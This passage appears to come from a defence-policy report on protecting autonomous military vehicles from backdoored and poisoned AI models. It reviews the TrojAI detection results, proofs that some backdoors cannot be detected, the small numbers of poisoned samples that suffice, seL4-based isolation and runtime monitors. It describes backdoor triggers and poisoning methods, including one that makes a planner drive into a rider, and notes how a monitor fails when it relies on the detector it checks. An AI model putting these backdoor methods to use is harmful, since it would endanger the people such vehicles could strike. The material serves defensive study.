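For 10,000 images, this is about 9.5%. Testers would need roughly 300,000 images to reach 95%, and more in practice because consecutive frames from one drive show nearly the same scene.

Testers would also have to notice the failure. A detector that misclassifies 10% of ordinary signs makes about 1,000 mistakes in a test of 10,000 signs, so one more would not stand out.

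If the trigger never occurs in ordinary scenes, testing on those scenes will never reveal the backdoor, however long the test runs. The trigger's rarity does not protect the vehicle, because the attacker decides when and where to show it. Testers could paste marks onto test images, but they would have to guess the right one. They could instead look for signs of a backdoor in the model itself.

### What the TrojAI program found

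IARPA announced its TrojAI program in 2019 and began work in 2020. Like a buyer, researchers received a finished model without seeing how its supplier had trained it, and had to decide whether it contained a trojan. A second phase, which began in 2022, added the task of removing trojans.

NIST and its partners trained collections of clean and backdoored models for a series of test rounds. One collection had 288 traffic-sign classifiers, half of them backdoored. Research teams developed detection software on a public set of models and submitted it in a sealed package. NIST then ran it on hidden models, on machines with no network connection, so nobody could inspect those models by hand. According to IARPA, a public leaderboard showed the results.

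The teams settled on two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's stored numbers without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the detector can be trained on similar clean and backdoored models. Trigger inversion searches for a small pattern that makes the model give the same wrong answer on many different images. Fooling a clean model this way usually takes a large or elaborate pattern, so a small one that works on almost every image suggests a backdoor. Trigger inversion takes far more computing than weight analysis, but it was arguably the more successful method, especially as models grew.

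The table gives the best trigger-inversion scores that Reese and colleagues list. Each score is an AUC, the probability that the software rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

| Type of model | Rounds | Best score in each round |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | 5 | 0.86 to 0.93 |
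| Object detectors | 2 | 0.93 and 0.96 |
| Smaller language models | 5 | 0.92 to 0.95 |
| Agents trained by reward in a simple simulated world | 2 | 1.00 in both |
| Detectors of malicious apps and network traffic | 2 | 0.99 and 0.71 |
| Large language models | 1 | 1.00 |

These are good scores, but a program office would face a different mix of models. Suppose a detection tool catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. In a test where half the models have backdoors, nine out of ten flagged models would be backdoored. If an office screened 1,000 supplied models and only one had a backdoor, the tool would flag about 100 clean models and probably the backdoored one, so a flag would justify a closer look but not much more.

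The perfect score on large language models came from a fairly easy test, which explains why the final report's summary still describes them as an unsolved security problem. Each backdoor had a fixed trigger phrase and a fixed response, and had to work more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators ran the four detectors with perfect scores on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, performance varied widely and in the worst case fell to about the level of guessing. In the same kind of check on smaller question-answering models, the typical score fell by less than 0.05, so unreliable backdoors are not always harder to find. They still matter to an army, because an attacker who can show the trigger to many vehicles doesn't need it to work every time.

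Detection software was often fitted too closely to the test round it was built for, so tools that did well on one set of image classifiers sometimes did poorly on the next. Changes in a model's training settings could also make the tools less reliable, and adapting a method from images to text took substantial work. Clean models can trigger false alarms because they sometimes learn false shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. Reese and colleagues call these "natural trojans". An enemy could exploit them just as well as a planted backdoor, so a program office has reason to investigate them.

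The program concluded that its removal methods could weaken a backdoor, but that nobody could be certain a treated model was clean. Reese and colleagues recommend combining several defences and having a dedicated team attack models before critical use.

*Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) reports tests on 216 backdoored object detectors and 72 clean ones. The backdoors make a detector mislabel an object, miss it or report one that isn't there. A supply truck using such a detector could fail to stop for a soldier in the road, or stop when nothing is there.

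### A proof that some backdoors cannot be found

TrojAI's scores came from backdoors that its evaluators had planted using known methods. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a more capable attacker could plant some backdoors that are undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions.

Their definition compares two training procedures. The honest one produces a classifier h, which answers +1 or −1. The malicious one produces a classifier h̃ and a secret key. With the key, the attacker can turn any input x into a very similar input x′ for which

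h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell h̃ from h appreciably better than guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

One method can put a backdoor in any model using digital signatures, which also protect software updates. The backdoored model checks each input for a valid signature, hidden in slight changes to the input's values, and changes its answer if it finds one. Without the key, finding even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ is as hard as forging a signature. Seeing triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones. This guarantee holds against someone who can only send the model inputs and read its answers. An inspector who can examine the model's internals might find the part that checks signatures.

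The other result is stronger, because it holds even if the inspector has every weight and all the training data, but it covers fewer models. The malicious trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that training starts from. Detecting this would require solving a mathematical problem that researchers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. Goldwasser and colleagues proved the result for random Fourier features, an older method that applies random waves to the input, and for a network with one layer of random units. The proof doesn't cover modern object detectors, which have many trained layers.

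Both constructions also depend on small, exact changes to the input. An attacker who can alter the digital image inside the vehicle could make these changes, but one who can only put an object in front of a camera would struggle to.

Most backdoors in the literature come from poisoned data, and a data supplier has less power than Goldwasser's trainer. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that if poisoned labels alone can teach a model to recognise a trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can recover the trigger rule by running the same training procedure. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, the model can't learn it either, and the attack fails. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models, every effective backdoor could be recovered.

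This helps investigators more than buyers. A program office has no examples of triggered inputs when it accepts a vehicle, but after several suspicious failures it might have some, and could use them to block a whole family of triggers. The proof covers only recovering the rule, not detecting a backdoor beforehand or removing it. It also excludes attackers who tailor the poisoned images to a secret key or tamper with the weights.

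Goldwasser and colleagues leave open the possibility of removing a backdoor without detecting it, and they examine three ways of trying:

- The buyer can supply the random numbers and require proof that the trainer followed the agreed procedure. The proof takes much more computing than the training itself, and the method doesn't suit a buyer who is paying for the trainer's expertise as well as its computers.
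- The buyer can train the model further. The signature-based backdoor can be built to survive this, while for the stronger kind the question remains open.
- The vehicle can add random noise to each input, as in the randomised smoothing used against altered signs. This works only if the buyer knows how large the attacker's changes can be, and an attacker who knows the noise level can prepare for it.

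### How many poisoned examples are enough

Researchers used to describe the amount of poisoned data as a percentage of the training set, which made large models seem safer because an attacker who needs 0.1% of the data has to supply far more of it as the dataset grows. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

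About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size tested, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. An attack with 100 documents failed. In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered most, even when the clean data increased from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

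Further training on clean text slowly weakened a related backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive the full safety training that a commercial model receives. Anthropic, which took part in the study, describes the backdoors as simple and the behaviours as low-stakes.

The result does not carry over directly to a vehicle's cameras. The closest evidence comes from models that learn from images and their captions. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) found that attacks on such models succeed once there are enough poisoned examples, after which the success rate levels off. This fits the idea that the number of poisoned examples matters. Triggers in the text passed 80% success on the paper's measures with 75 to 250 examples. A camera trigger may need more because it has to work at many distances and angles. *BackdoorVLM* (2025),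 which tested models that answer questions about images, found that some image triggers did poorly when 1% of the data was poisoned but worked reliably at about 5%.

Experiments on driving and robot control also give their results as percentages:

- *BadDreamer* (2026) poisoned 2.5% or 5% of the data used to fine-tune a model that predicts what a car will see next. When a delivery rider in a yellow helmet approached, the model predicted an empty road, and the planning software drove straight into the rider.
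- *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) poisoned 1% of the demonstrations used to train robot-control models, and reported average success rates of 75% to 80% in making the robot follow the attacker's chosen movements.
- *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) used 10% to 40% to make a simulated car swerve left when two vehicles overtook it together. The higher rates made its ordinary driving worse, which would make the attack easier to notice.

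In a perception dataset of a million images, 1% is 10,000 poisoned images, while a fixed number might be a few hundred. Nobody yet knows which is the better guide for an object detector. A contract that limits unverified data to a small percentage is therefore a poor safeguard, since a few hundred images would fit easily within the limit. The language-model result applies more directly to vehicles that use a large general-purpose model to choose their actions.

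No public source documents a backdoor attack on a fielded military vehicle. The incidents that Reese and colleagues cite are mostly thefts of code and trade secrets by insiders. The closest to a backdoor attack is an allegation that an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, sabotaged the training of a model. An army might keep an attack secret or fail to recognise it, because a triggered failure would look like an ordinary detection error. But there is no public evidence from which to estimate how often such attacks happen.

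### Model files that run code

Loading a model file can be dangerous even if nobody uses the model. Many developers have shared models in Python's pickle format, which PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, long loaded without restriction. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding saved objects, and these can include calls to other functions, so opening a hostile file can run the attacker's commands with the developer's permissions. The attacker might then reach the training data, the source code or a signing key, even if the developer soon deletes the model.

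Safer formats store only numbers and a description of how to arrange them. The best-known is Safetensors, from the model-sharing company Hugging Face. Recent versions of PyTorch also restrict by default what a pickle file can do. These measures stop hostile code in the weight file, but they don't detect poisoned weights, which are ordinary numbers and load normally. Some models also come with separate program files, which developers have to review like any other code.

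Model signing addresses a different problem, the replacement of a good model after its supplier has released it. It works like code signing and covers every file in the model, including its settings. Reese and colleagues describe how researchers at Wiz, a security company, gained unauthorised access to private models on Hugging Face and to customers' AI files on a service run by the software company SAP. If an attacker had used such access to replace a signed model, a customer who checked the signature would have noticed the change.

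As with code, a valid signature doesn't show that the model was clean when the supplier signed it. The buyer would learn more from a signed record of the dataset, training code and starting model, similar to a build attestation for ordinary software. Checking that record by retraining the model is harder than checking a software build by repeating it, because training the same model twice on graphics processors often gives slightly different weights, and the hashes then differ even if nobody has cheated.

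### What each defence assumes

| Defence | What has to be true for it to work |
|---|---|
| Data provenance | The records are honest back to the source, and no approved contributor is hostile |
| Filtering the data | Poisoned examples look statistically different from clean ones |
| Trusted retraining | The new data and any starting model are clean |
| Backdoor detection | The inspector can examine the weights, and the trigger is of a kind the software can reconstruct |
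| Pruning | The backdoor uses parts of the model that ordinary work doesn't need |
| Independent models | The suppliers don't share poisoned data or a backdoored starting model |

Records of where training data came from narrow the search for poisoned data without anyone having to examine the images. A manufacturer that records its own driving data knows more about its origin than one that collects images from the internet, but it may still send the data to an outside company for labelling. An AI bill of materials, which the US Army has considered under Project Linchpin, could at least help identify every model that used a dataset later found to be poisoned.

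Filters can catch crude poisoning. In tests reported by *RPP* (2026), an established method that looks for unusual patterns in a model's internal responses found 93.1% of BadNets-style poisoned images but only 12.1% of those from Narcissus, an attack that leaves the labels correct. Another filter, ASSET, found 92.1% of the Narcissus images but only 52.9% of those from a different attack. False alarms are also a problem. The first filter wrongly flagged 5.6% of clean images in the BadNets test, which would mean about 56,000 in a dataset of a million.

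Retraining from scratch avoids backdoors that survive fine-tuning, and it is realistic for a modest object detector if the program office owns the data. Most offices could not afford to retrain a large vision-language model, so they would have to trust the starting model or rely on detection.

Detecting a backdoor requires suitable sample images as well as the model's weights. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) reconstructs triggers in models that link images with text. With 1,000 sample images, its reconstructed triggers activated the backdoor 95% of the time on average, but with 100 images the rate fell to 60%. On one of the ten datasets, it fell from 84% to 1%. A vendor may refuse to hand over the weights because they are commercially valuable. A program office therefore needs to secure access in the contract, for itself or for an independent laboratory.

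Pruning, which removes neurons that seem to serve the backdoor, had poor results in TrojAI, although the backdoor neurons in BadNets made it look promising. TrojAI scored each repair by multiplying the share of the backdoor's success that it removed by the share of ordinary accuracy that it kept, so a repair that removed 90% of the attack's success and kept 90% of the accuracy would score 0.81. For clean models, only the accuracy counted. On traffic-sign classifiers, a simple pruning method averaged 0.52, and it damaged clean models so much that pruning every model as a precaution would ruin many good ones.

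A method from SRI, a research institute, scored 0.94 on the same task. It corrects the model's internal signals as it runs by comparing them with those from 300 reference images. However, SRI had trained its software on known backdoored sign classifiers, and the attack succeeded more often when the reference images came from a different source. Selective amnesia, another TrojAI method, trains the model on random labels to erase both the backdoor and the model's ability to do its ordinary task, then retrains it for that task on a small clean dataset. Its developers reported better results than earlier methods on images and text, but it does not guarantee that the backdoor is gone.

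Comparing independently trained models can protect a vehicle without anyone having to find the backdoor. If two suppliers train sign detectors separately, a trigger planted in one is unlikely to affect the other, and the vehicle can treat a disagreement between them as a warning. This protection is lost if both suppliers started from the same backdoored model, so the buyer has to ask where each model came from. Ordinary errors also cause disagreements. If each detector is wrong on 10% of signs, independently of the other, exactly one will be wrong on 18% of them. A truck that stopped at every disagreement would make little progress, so the planner needs a milder response, such as slowing down until a closer view resolves the disagreement.

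## The DARPA helicopter project and the isolation of critical software from learned components

Supplier checks and backdoor detectors reduce the risk of hostile software on a vehicle but can't rule it out. Engineers can also assume that an attacker will take over some of the software, and build the vehicle so that this software can't reach the steering or brakes. DARPA tested the idea in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) program, which ended with a helicopter flying normally while malicious code ran on board.

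HACMS relied on formal verification, which uses a computer-checked mathematical proof to show that a program meets a stated specification. Unlike a test, which covers only the inputs tried, a proof covers every possible input as long as its assumptions hold.

### Three rounds of attack

Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, who managed the work at DARPA, describe three 18-month phases in *The HACMS program* (2017). The aircraft team developed its methods on an open-source quadcopter, and Boeing engineers then applied them to the Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two pilots. A ground team worked on a small Army robot and a self-driving heavy transporter truck, according to Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*.

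A red team of professional security testers first examined the unmodified vehicles. Given six weeks, all the documentation and the source code, they found serious flaws in every vehicle. They connected to the quadcopter in flight, made it ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew the aircraft themselves. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an account by some of the researchers, reports that the testers could also have crashed the original helicopter or diverted it anywhere they liked.

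In the first phase, the researchers rewrote much of the quadcopter's software in Ivory, a language designed to prevent memory errors. The new version had about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code and did almost everything the old one could. The team proved that it was free of memory errors, that it would drop any malformed or unauthenticated message, and that every valid message it received would eventually reach the motor controller. Jamming could still stop a message from arriving. The testers spent another six weeks trying to disrupt the aircraft by radio and failed.

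The second phase was more realistic, because few builders can replace all of a vehicle's software. The researchers added an unverified camera program, which ran on ordinary Linux in a sealed-off part of the computer called a partition. They gave the testers administrator rights inside that partition, as if an attack on the camera had already succeeded. The testers could not break out of the partition. When they attacked during flight, they destroyed the camera program, but the quadcopter kept flying under control.

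In February 2017, the helicopter flew a course in Arizona with a safety pilot on board. Rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick inserted during maintenance attacked its mission computer. They compromised some subsystems, but the pilot never had to touch the controls. In 2021, DARPA invited hackers at the DEF CON convention to attack the quadcopter, and they failed too. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* reports that attackers got into a conventional quadcopter, used for comparison, through a flaw in its camera, replaced its encryption keys and flew it to their own base.

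These results are strong evidence because the testers had more knowledge and access than most real attackers would. However, HACMS assumed that the hardware was sound, and it mostly excluded attackers who had physical access to the vehicle. The tests therefore provide little evidence about a truck that an enemy has captured, or one whose circuit boards a supplier has altered.

### What the seL4 proof covers

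The partitions depended on seL4, a microkernel developed in Australia. A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls memory and decides which program runs. A microkernel contains only the functions that need full privileges, so seL4 is small enough to verify, with about 10,000 lines of C code.

seL4's developers wrote a precise specification of what the kernel should do, then proved that the C code never does anything else. They used this result to prove that a program on seL4 can't change data without permission, read another program's data without permission, or acquire more permissions than the system's designers planned. On some processors, the proof extends to the compiled program, so a faulty compiler couldn't undermine it.

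The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the developers took for granted. The table relates the main assumptions to a vehicle.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The hardware works as documented | A supplier tampers with a chip, or radiation changes a value in memory |
| About 340 lines of low-level code and 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct | A mistake in them weakens the kernel |
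| Devices that write directly to memory behave properly | A hostile camera or graphics processor overwrites the kernel |
| Programs can't learn secrets from timing (needed only for the secrecy proof) | A program infers part of a key from how long another program takes |

Fisher and colleagues give an example of why such lists matter. Researchers who tested C compilers with random programs found 325 bugs, including some in CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness. CompCert's bugs were in a part the proof didn't cover and in its description of the hardware. The researchers found no wrong-code errors in the verified part after six years of processor time.

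According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), developers recently extended the seL4 kernel's security proofs to 64-bit Arm processors, which many robots use, but have not finished proving protection against timing leaks. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* states that some properties hold only for certain platforms and settings. A supplier can truthfully advertise a verified kernel and run it in an unverified configuration, so a program office has to ask which proofs apply to the exact processor and settings in the vehicle.

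### Partitioning a truck's software

Boeing's engineers moved the helicopter's existing software onto seL4 in stages. Engineers could treat the supply truck in the earlier examples the same way:

1. They put all the existing software, including Linux, into one virtual machine, which is a simulated computer running on top of seL4. This adds no security yet, because the camera software and the driving software are still together.
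2. They split the software into partitions with separate memory. The camera driver and object detector go into one, the radio into another and the brake controller into a third.
3. They write down which partitions may communicate. The detector may send a list of obstacles to the planner, but it has no channel to the brake controller.
4. At start-up, a small program gives each partition the permissions in this plan. The processor then checks every memory access against a table that only the kernel can change. The detector's table doesn't include the brake controller's memory, so any attempt to write there fails.
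5. They restrict the camera and the graphics processor in the same way, using a hardware unit that limits which memory each device can reach.
6. They rewrite the most critical partitions as small programs that don't need Linux, which gives an attacker less code to exploit.

If the detector's model file contains hidden commands that take over its partition, the attacker can crash the detector, alter its images or send a false list of obstacles, but can't reprogram the brake controller or send it orders. The fifth step is especially important for learned components, because they often run on a graphics processor that writes directly to memory.

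More partitions give stronger isolation, but each message between them takes time, and dividing old software is expensive. Boeing's team left the helicopter's camera and Wi-Fi software on Linux because rewriting it would have cost more than it was worth.

### Stopping a truck that believes a wrong answer

*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* acknowledges that an attacker who controls the camera partition can still send incorrect data to the mission software. The helicopter's mission software checked the data it received. Such a check can reject a garbled message, or an obstacle that jumps 50 metres in a tenth of a second, but it can't reject "no obstacle ahead", because that message is valid and usually true. A detector misled by a printed pattern or a backdoor trigger can send that message without any hostile code running. An autonomous truck can then hit a soldier in front of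 it even though every partition is working as designed.

In runtime assurance, a simple, trusted monitor watches an untrusted component and switches to a safe fallback when the vehicle is about to cross a limit. In its third phase, HACMS built such a monitor, a geofence that overrode the helicopter's other software if the aircraft was about to leave its permitted area. The researchers proved the geofence correct and ran it on seL4, which protected it from tampering.

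For the truck, the limit is the distance it needs to stop. At speed v, with a delay t before the brakes act and a deceleration a, that distance is

vt + v²/(2a)

At 10 m/s, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking at 4 m/s², it comes to

10 × 0.2 + 10²/(2 × 4) = 2 + 12.5 = 14.5 metres

The monitor must therefore trigger braking before the gap to the obstacle shrinks to 14.5 metres. If it checks ten times a second, the truck can cover another metre between checks, so the threshold should be at least 15.5 metres, plus an allowance for errors in measuring the gap. Mud might reduce deceleration to 2.5 m/s², which would raise the stopping distance to 22 metres, so a monitor set for dry ground would brake too late.

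Such a monitor is short enough that engineers could prove it triggers braking whenever the measured gap falls below the threshold, but the proof would not show that the measurement is right. If the detector supplying the gap has misclassified a fallen tree as tall grass and reports 60 metres of clear ground, the monitor does not stop the truck, because it relies on the component it was meant to check.

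The monitor therefore needs its own source of information, such as a lidar system that treats anything solid as an obstacle without trying to identify it. A monitor this cautious will also stop the truck for actual tall grass, and an enemy can halt the truck with an empty box. Stopping is a reasonable fallback on a public road but a poor one under fire, and an aircraft needs a different fallback, such as circling or landing.

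DARPA's Assured Autonomy program, announced in 2017, applied runtime assurance to learned components. In one project, an aircraft taxied along a runway by camera. A neural network estimated the aircraft's distance from the centre line, monitors checked whether the estimate could be trusted, and a simpler controller could slow or stop the aircraft. A runway is a favourable case because its position is known and satellite positioning can be used to check the network's estimate. A map can't provide a similar check when a vehicle must detect a soldier who has just stepped onto a track.

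Researchers at Kansas State University, whose tools help engineers build systems on seL4, can now generate monitors automatically from contracts. A contract states what a component may assume about its inputs and what it must guarantee about its outputs. Engineers can use the same contract for a proof, for tests and for checks while the vehicle is running.

### Proofs about the neural network itself

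A monitor would matter less if engineers could prove the detector was right. They can use neural-network verification to try to prove that a statement holds for every input in a given range, often by calculating the lowest and highest values each neuron can produce.

A neuron might output 2a − 3b + 1, or zero if that is negative. If a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.2, the smallest possible output is 0.8 − 0.6 + 1 = 1.2 and the largest is 1.2 − 0.3 + 1 = 1.9. The tool passes these limits to the next layer and repeats the calculation through the final layer. If the lowest possible score for "person" is still above the highest possible score for anything else, no input in the range can change the answer.

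The limits grow looser with each layer, because the calculation combines worst cases that may never occur together. An exact method instead considers two cases for each neuron, one where it outputs zero and one where it doesn't. With 300 such neurons there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 91 digits, but tools can discard most of them. In 2017, a tool called Reluplex proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks of this size. Camera detectors are far larger, and the National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025), a study that DARPA requested, notes that proof methods can have difficulty scaling to large networks.

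The size of an image detector may be an easier problem than specifying what it should do. The collision-avoidance networks took in a few numbers, such as the distance and speed of another aircraft, so engineers could state exactly what the network should do when the other aircraft was far away. Nobody can write an equation that tells whether a million pixels show a soldier. Researchers instead mostly prove that small changes to an image won't alter the detector's answer, as with the certified defences for road signs. A detector that consistently misses soldiers in the rain could still meet that standard.

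Army and DARPA staff still treated the problem as unsolved in September 2025. In *Correct by Construction for LSCOA*, Mills, Kapadia and Price (2025) warn that large neural networks give adversaries new ways to corrupt data and exploit algorithms. They list two DARPA programs that might help, one that combines learning with logical reasoning and another that seeks assurance that robots controlled by large general-purpose models will follow orders.

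### From demonstrations to vehicles in service

There is little public evidence that armed forces use the HACMS methods in the field. The National Academies committee saw no use of formal methods in defence department systems, although it thought there might be some in classified settings. *Provable Security* (Shull, 2026), a set of slides from the department's head of advanced computing and software, reports more than 20 successful transitions of DARPA's tools to acquisition programs. The slides don't name them, and a transition can mean anything from a trial to regular use. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 is used across a wide range of sectors* lists commercial products, such as a voice system for air traffic controllers, but classes the HACMS vehicles as technology demonstrations. It also says that many uses are not public.

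Several projects are closer to military vehicles:

- Mills and colleagues report that the Army used formal methods to secure a Polaris MRZR, a light off-road vehicle, in a 2024 DARPA test. Even after breaking in, the testers couldn't make it do anything its operator had not approved.
- A company called Trusted Science and Technology is moving ROS 2 onto seL4 for Army ground vehicles that use the Robotic Technology Kernel. By 2026 it had working proofs of concept, but it had not finished the integration or added the planned security functions.
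- Collins Aerospace ran its drone autonomy software on seL4 in a simulated surveillance mission with several aircraft, as Cofer (2025) reports in *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System*. The software needed no changes. Two of its applications ran outside seL4, because support for several processor cores was unfinished.

The Collins demonstration shows that the software can run on seL4, but it corresponds roughly to the first step of the truck example. Cofer points out that the kernel controls everything entering and leaving the virtual machine. But the mission planning and autonomous behaviours still share one Linux system inside the virtual machine. The firewall and behaviour monitor were future work.

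Collins did this work under PROVERS, a DARPA program that aims to make proof tools usable by ordinary engineers. DARPA is also funding larger trials, called Capstones, on systems already in service. In June 2025 the Air Force chose the MQ-9 Reaper drone for the first one, according to DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025). Testing a typical software upgrade on an older weapon system can take 12 to 18 months, and DARPA hopes to shorten this by finding faults while programmers are still writing the code. Each Capstone lasts about 24 months and will measure cost, time, resilience and the expertise required. Smaller projects under DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems Capstone* will have red teams attack a system before and after engineers apply the tools, which should give much better evidence than a count of transitions.

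The Senate Armed Services Committee has told the Pentagon to plan how to move DARPA's methods into production. Shull's draft answer sets out five ascending levels, each with something a contract could require.

| Level | What the contractor delivers | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A description of the system's architecture, extracted automatically | Know what is really in the system |
| 2 | A description of all valid inputs at every interface | Reject unexpected data |
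| 3 | A certificate of memory safety | Prevent corrupted or leaked data |
| 4 | Models and proofs of stated properties | Show that the system meets particular mission needs |
| 5 | Full specifications, with proofs of security against defined threats | Resist those threats |

The ladder is sensible because a program can benefit from the lower levels without employing a mathematician. However, none of the five deliverables concerns a learned model's accuracy, so a truck could reach level 5 for its braking software and still have a detector that fails to detect people.

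### What the National Academies recommended

Commercial companies often produce better-protected software than defence contractors, and *Defense Software for a Contested Future* attributes much of the difference to incentives. A commercial product faces attacks from the internet every day, and customers can leave if it fails. A weapon may be in service for years before an enemy attacks it, so simple bugs can survive until combat. The committee also found that the department has forbidden contractors to design for future needs or penalised them for doing so, which saves money at first but makes later changes slow and expensive.

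It recommends that contracts cover support for a system's whole expected life, with agreed terms for fixing vulnerabilities. It also recommends building systems on platforms that several suppliers can extend, so that a program office can replace a poor component without replacing its main contractor.

The committee prefers security evidence that a computer can check to documents that people have to read. A supplier would maintain an assurance case, a structured argument that the software is secure, supported by test results, tool reports and proofs. Automated tools would update and recheck this evidence whenever the code changed, and any failed check would show up immediately. A signed statement that programmers followed a secure process can be out of date after the next change.

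The department should also strongly encourage programmers to use memory-safe languages such as Rust, Go and SPARK instead of C and C++. In C, data that overruns its slot in memory can let an attacker run commands. Rust rejects many such mistakes before the program runs and stops the program if one occurs later. If PackMap were written in Rust, a malformed map could still crash it, but an attacker would be much less likely to take over the truck's computer through memory corruption. Rust programmers can also switch off some checks and call old C libraries, so a buyer should ask how much of the code does either.

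The committee wants formal methods used for the most critical components. It proposes that DARPA pay a group of specialists to join a few programs, write verified components and work with the contractors to integrate them. This seems more likely to work than requiring proofs from contractors, since few of them have people who can write proofs.

The committee made no recommendation on how to use machine learning because the technology was advancing too quickly for specific advice to last, and because the committee expected its general advice to apply anyway. It recommended a further study instead. The first reason was fair. The general advice does apply to the conventional code around a model, and automatic evidence also suits models, because a supplier can rerun tests with altered road signs after every retraining. But the committee's other main tools don't address weaknesses in a model's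 weights, so writing a detector in Rust instead of C++, for example, doesn't make it harder to mislead.

### The price of a proof

According to Fisher and colleagues, seL4 took about two person-years to design and write, and 11 more to prove correct. The proof has about 480,000 lines, or 48 for every line of code. At that rate, a million lines of driving software would need 1,100 person-years of proof. HACMS avoided this work by verifying a small part of the software and isolating the rest. Manufacturers can also reuse the kernel's proof, and *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* argues that systems built on seL4 can now cost less than traditional testing.

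Fisher and colleagues advise against verifying existing code, because it's easier to write a program and its proof together. Most military software already exists, so following this advice would mean paying to rewrite it. DARPA, however, promotes the Capstone tools as suitable for old code. Both can be right if the tools prove simpler properties. Facebook's Infer, for example, checks a change in under ten minutes, but it looks only for a few kinds of error. A program office should therefore ask what a supplier has proved before paying extra for "formal methods".

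Engineers have also had to rewrite proofs whenever the code or specification changed, according to Defense and Munitions' reporting on BAE Systems' part in PROVERS. Better organised proofs can reduce this work. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2025 Abstracts* (2025) reports that the share of seL4's Arm platforms with a verified kernel rose from 13% to 90% in a year, and that one new platform needed no work from proof specialists.

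AI is also starting to write proofs, which is safer than having it write unchecked code because a proof checker rejects any step that doesn't follow. The system in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark taken from seL4. This figure doesn't measure how much of the 11 person-years the system would have saved, because people had already written the specification and divided the work into provable pieces, and the theorems it missed may be the hardest.

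Collins gave AI more of the work in *Neuro-Symbolic Natural Language Requirements to Verified Implementations for Model-Based Systems Engineering*, in which Tahat, Hardin and colleagues (2026) asked an OpenAI coding model to turn English requirements for an infant incubator's temperature control into formal contracts. Working alone, the model ran for more than 33 minutes without finishing any contracts. With reusable rules and feedback from verification tools, it produced more than 40. In a second experiment, it took under 20 minutes to repair the program so that every check passed. The guided runs seem to have used a newer version of the model, so the rules may not explain all of the improvement, and an incubator is much simpler than a truck. Even so, the approach could make small verified components such as the braking monitor much less work to build.

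The checker can't verify that a contract matches what the engineers meant. If an AI system translates "stop before any obstacle" into "stop before any obstacle the detector reports", it can write a valid proof of the wrong requirement, so someone who understands the truck still has to read the contract.

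## The US Army's proposal for an AI bill of materials

In 2023, the US Army considered asking AI suppliers for an AI bill of materials (AI-BOM), which extends an ordinary software bill of materials (SBOM) to cover a trained model, its training data and how the supplier made the model. The Army dropped the idea within a year, after companies objected that the list would expose their trade secrets.

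Young Bang, a senior official in the Army's acquisition office, raised the idea with AI companies in Philadelphia in May 2023. According to AFCEA's *U.S. Army Is Considering AI Bill of Materials*, he wanted to know which datasets suppliers had used and what they had tested, to reduce the risk of trojans and poisoned data. He conceded that the answers might let someone reconstruct a supplier's algorithm, depending on what the Army asked for.

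### Project Linchpin and the request to industry

The AI-BOM was part of Project Linchpin, the Army's attempt to build one shared system for training, testing and delivering AI models so that each program wouldn't have to build its own. Bharat Patel started Linchpin in July 2022 in PEO IEW&S, the office that buys the Army's intelligence, electronic warfare and sensor equipment. In slides from August 2023, the office listed the AI-BOM as Linchpin's main addition to security (PEO IEW&S, 2023).

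On 30 October 2023, the office published two requests for information, which ask companies for advice without any commitment to buy. One concerned models that detect and classify objects, including in video from ground combat vehicles, so Linchpin's models had much in common with a supply truck's detector. The other concerned the AI-BOM. Breaking Defense's *Army moving out on AI BOM concept for Project Linchpin* reports that the Army asked what an AI-BOM would cost, which tools it would need, how well it would work and whether an alternative would work better.

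The Army wanted at least three things in it, which Trail of Bits' *Our response to the US Army’s RFI on developing AIBOM tools* describes in more detail:

- an SBOM of the software used to build and check the model
- a description of the model, including its architecture, training data, intended use and hyperparameters, which are the settings a developer chooses before training
- the history of the training data, including where it came from

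### What each side stood to lose

The Army's best argument is that a buyer can't trace a poisoned dataset without knowing which models were trained on it. Acceptance tests are unlikely to reveal a hidden trigger, so the first warning may come from outside, perhaps when a data company discovers that an employee tampered with its images. An army with no record of its models' training data then has to ask every supplier, some of which may have closed or lost their own records. Recording a dataset's name and version takes minutes at the time of training but may be impossible five years later.

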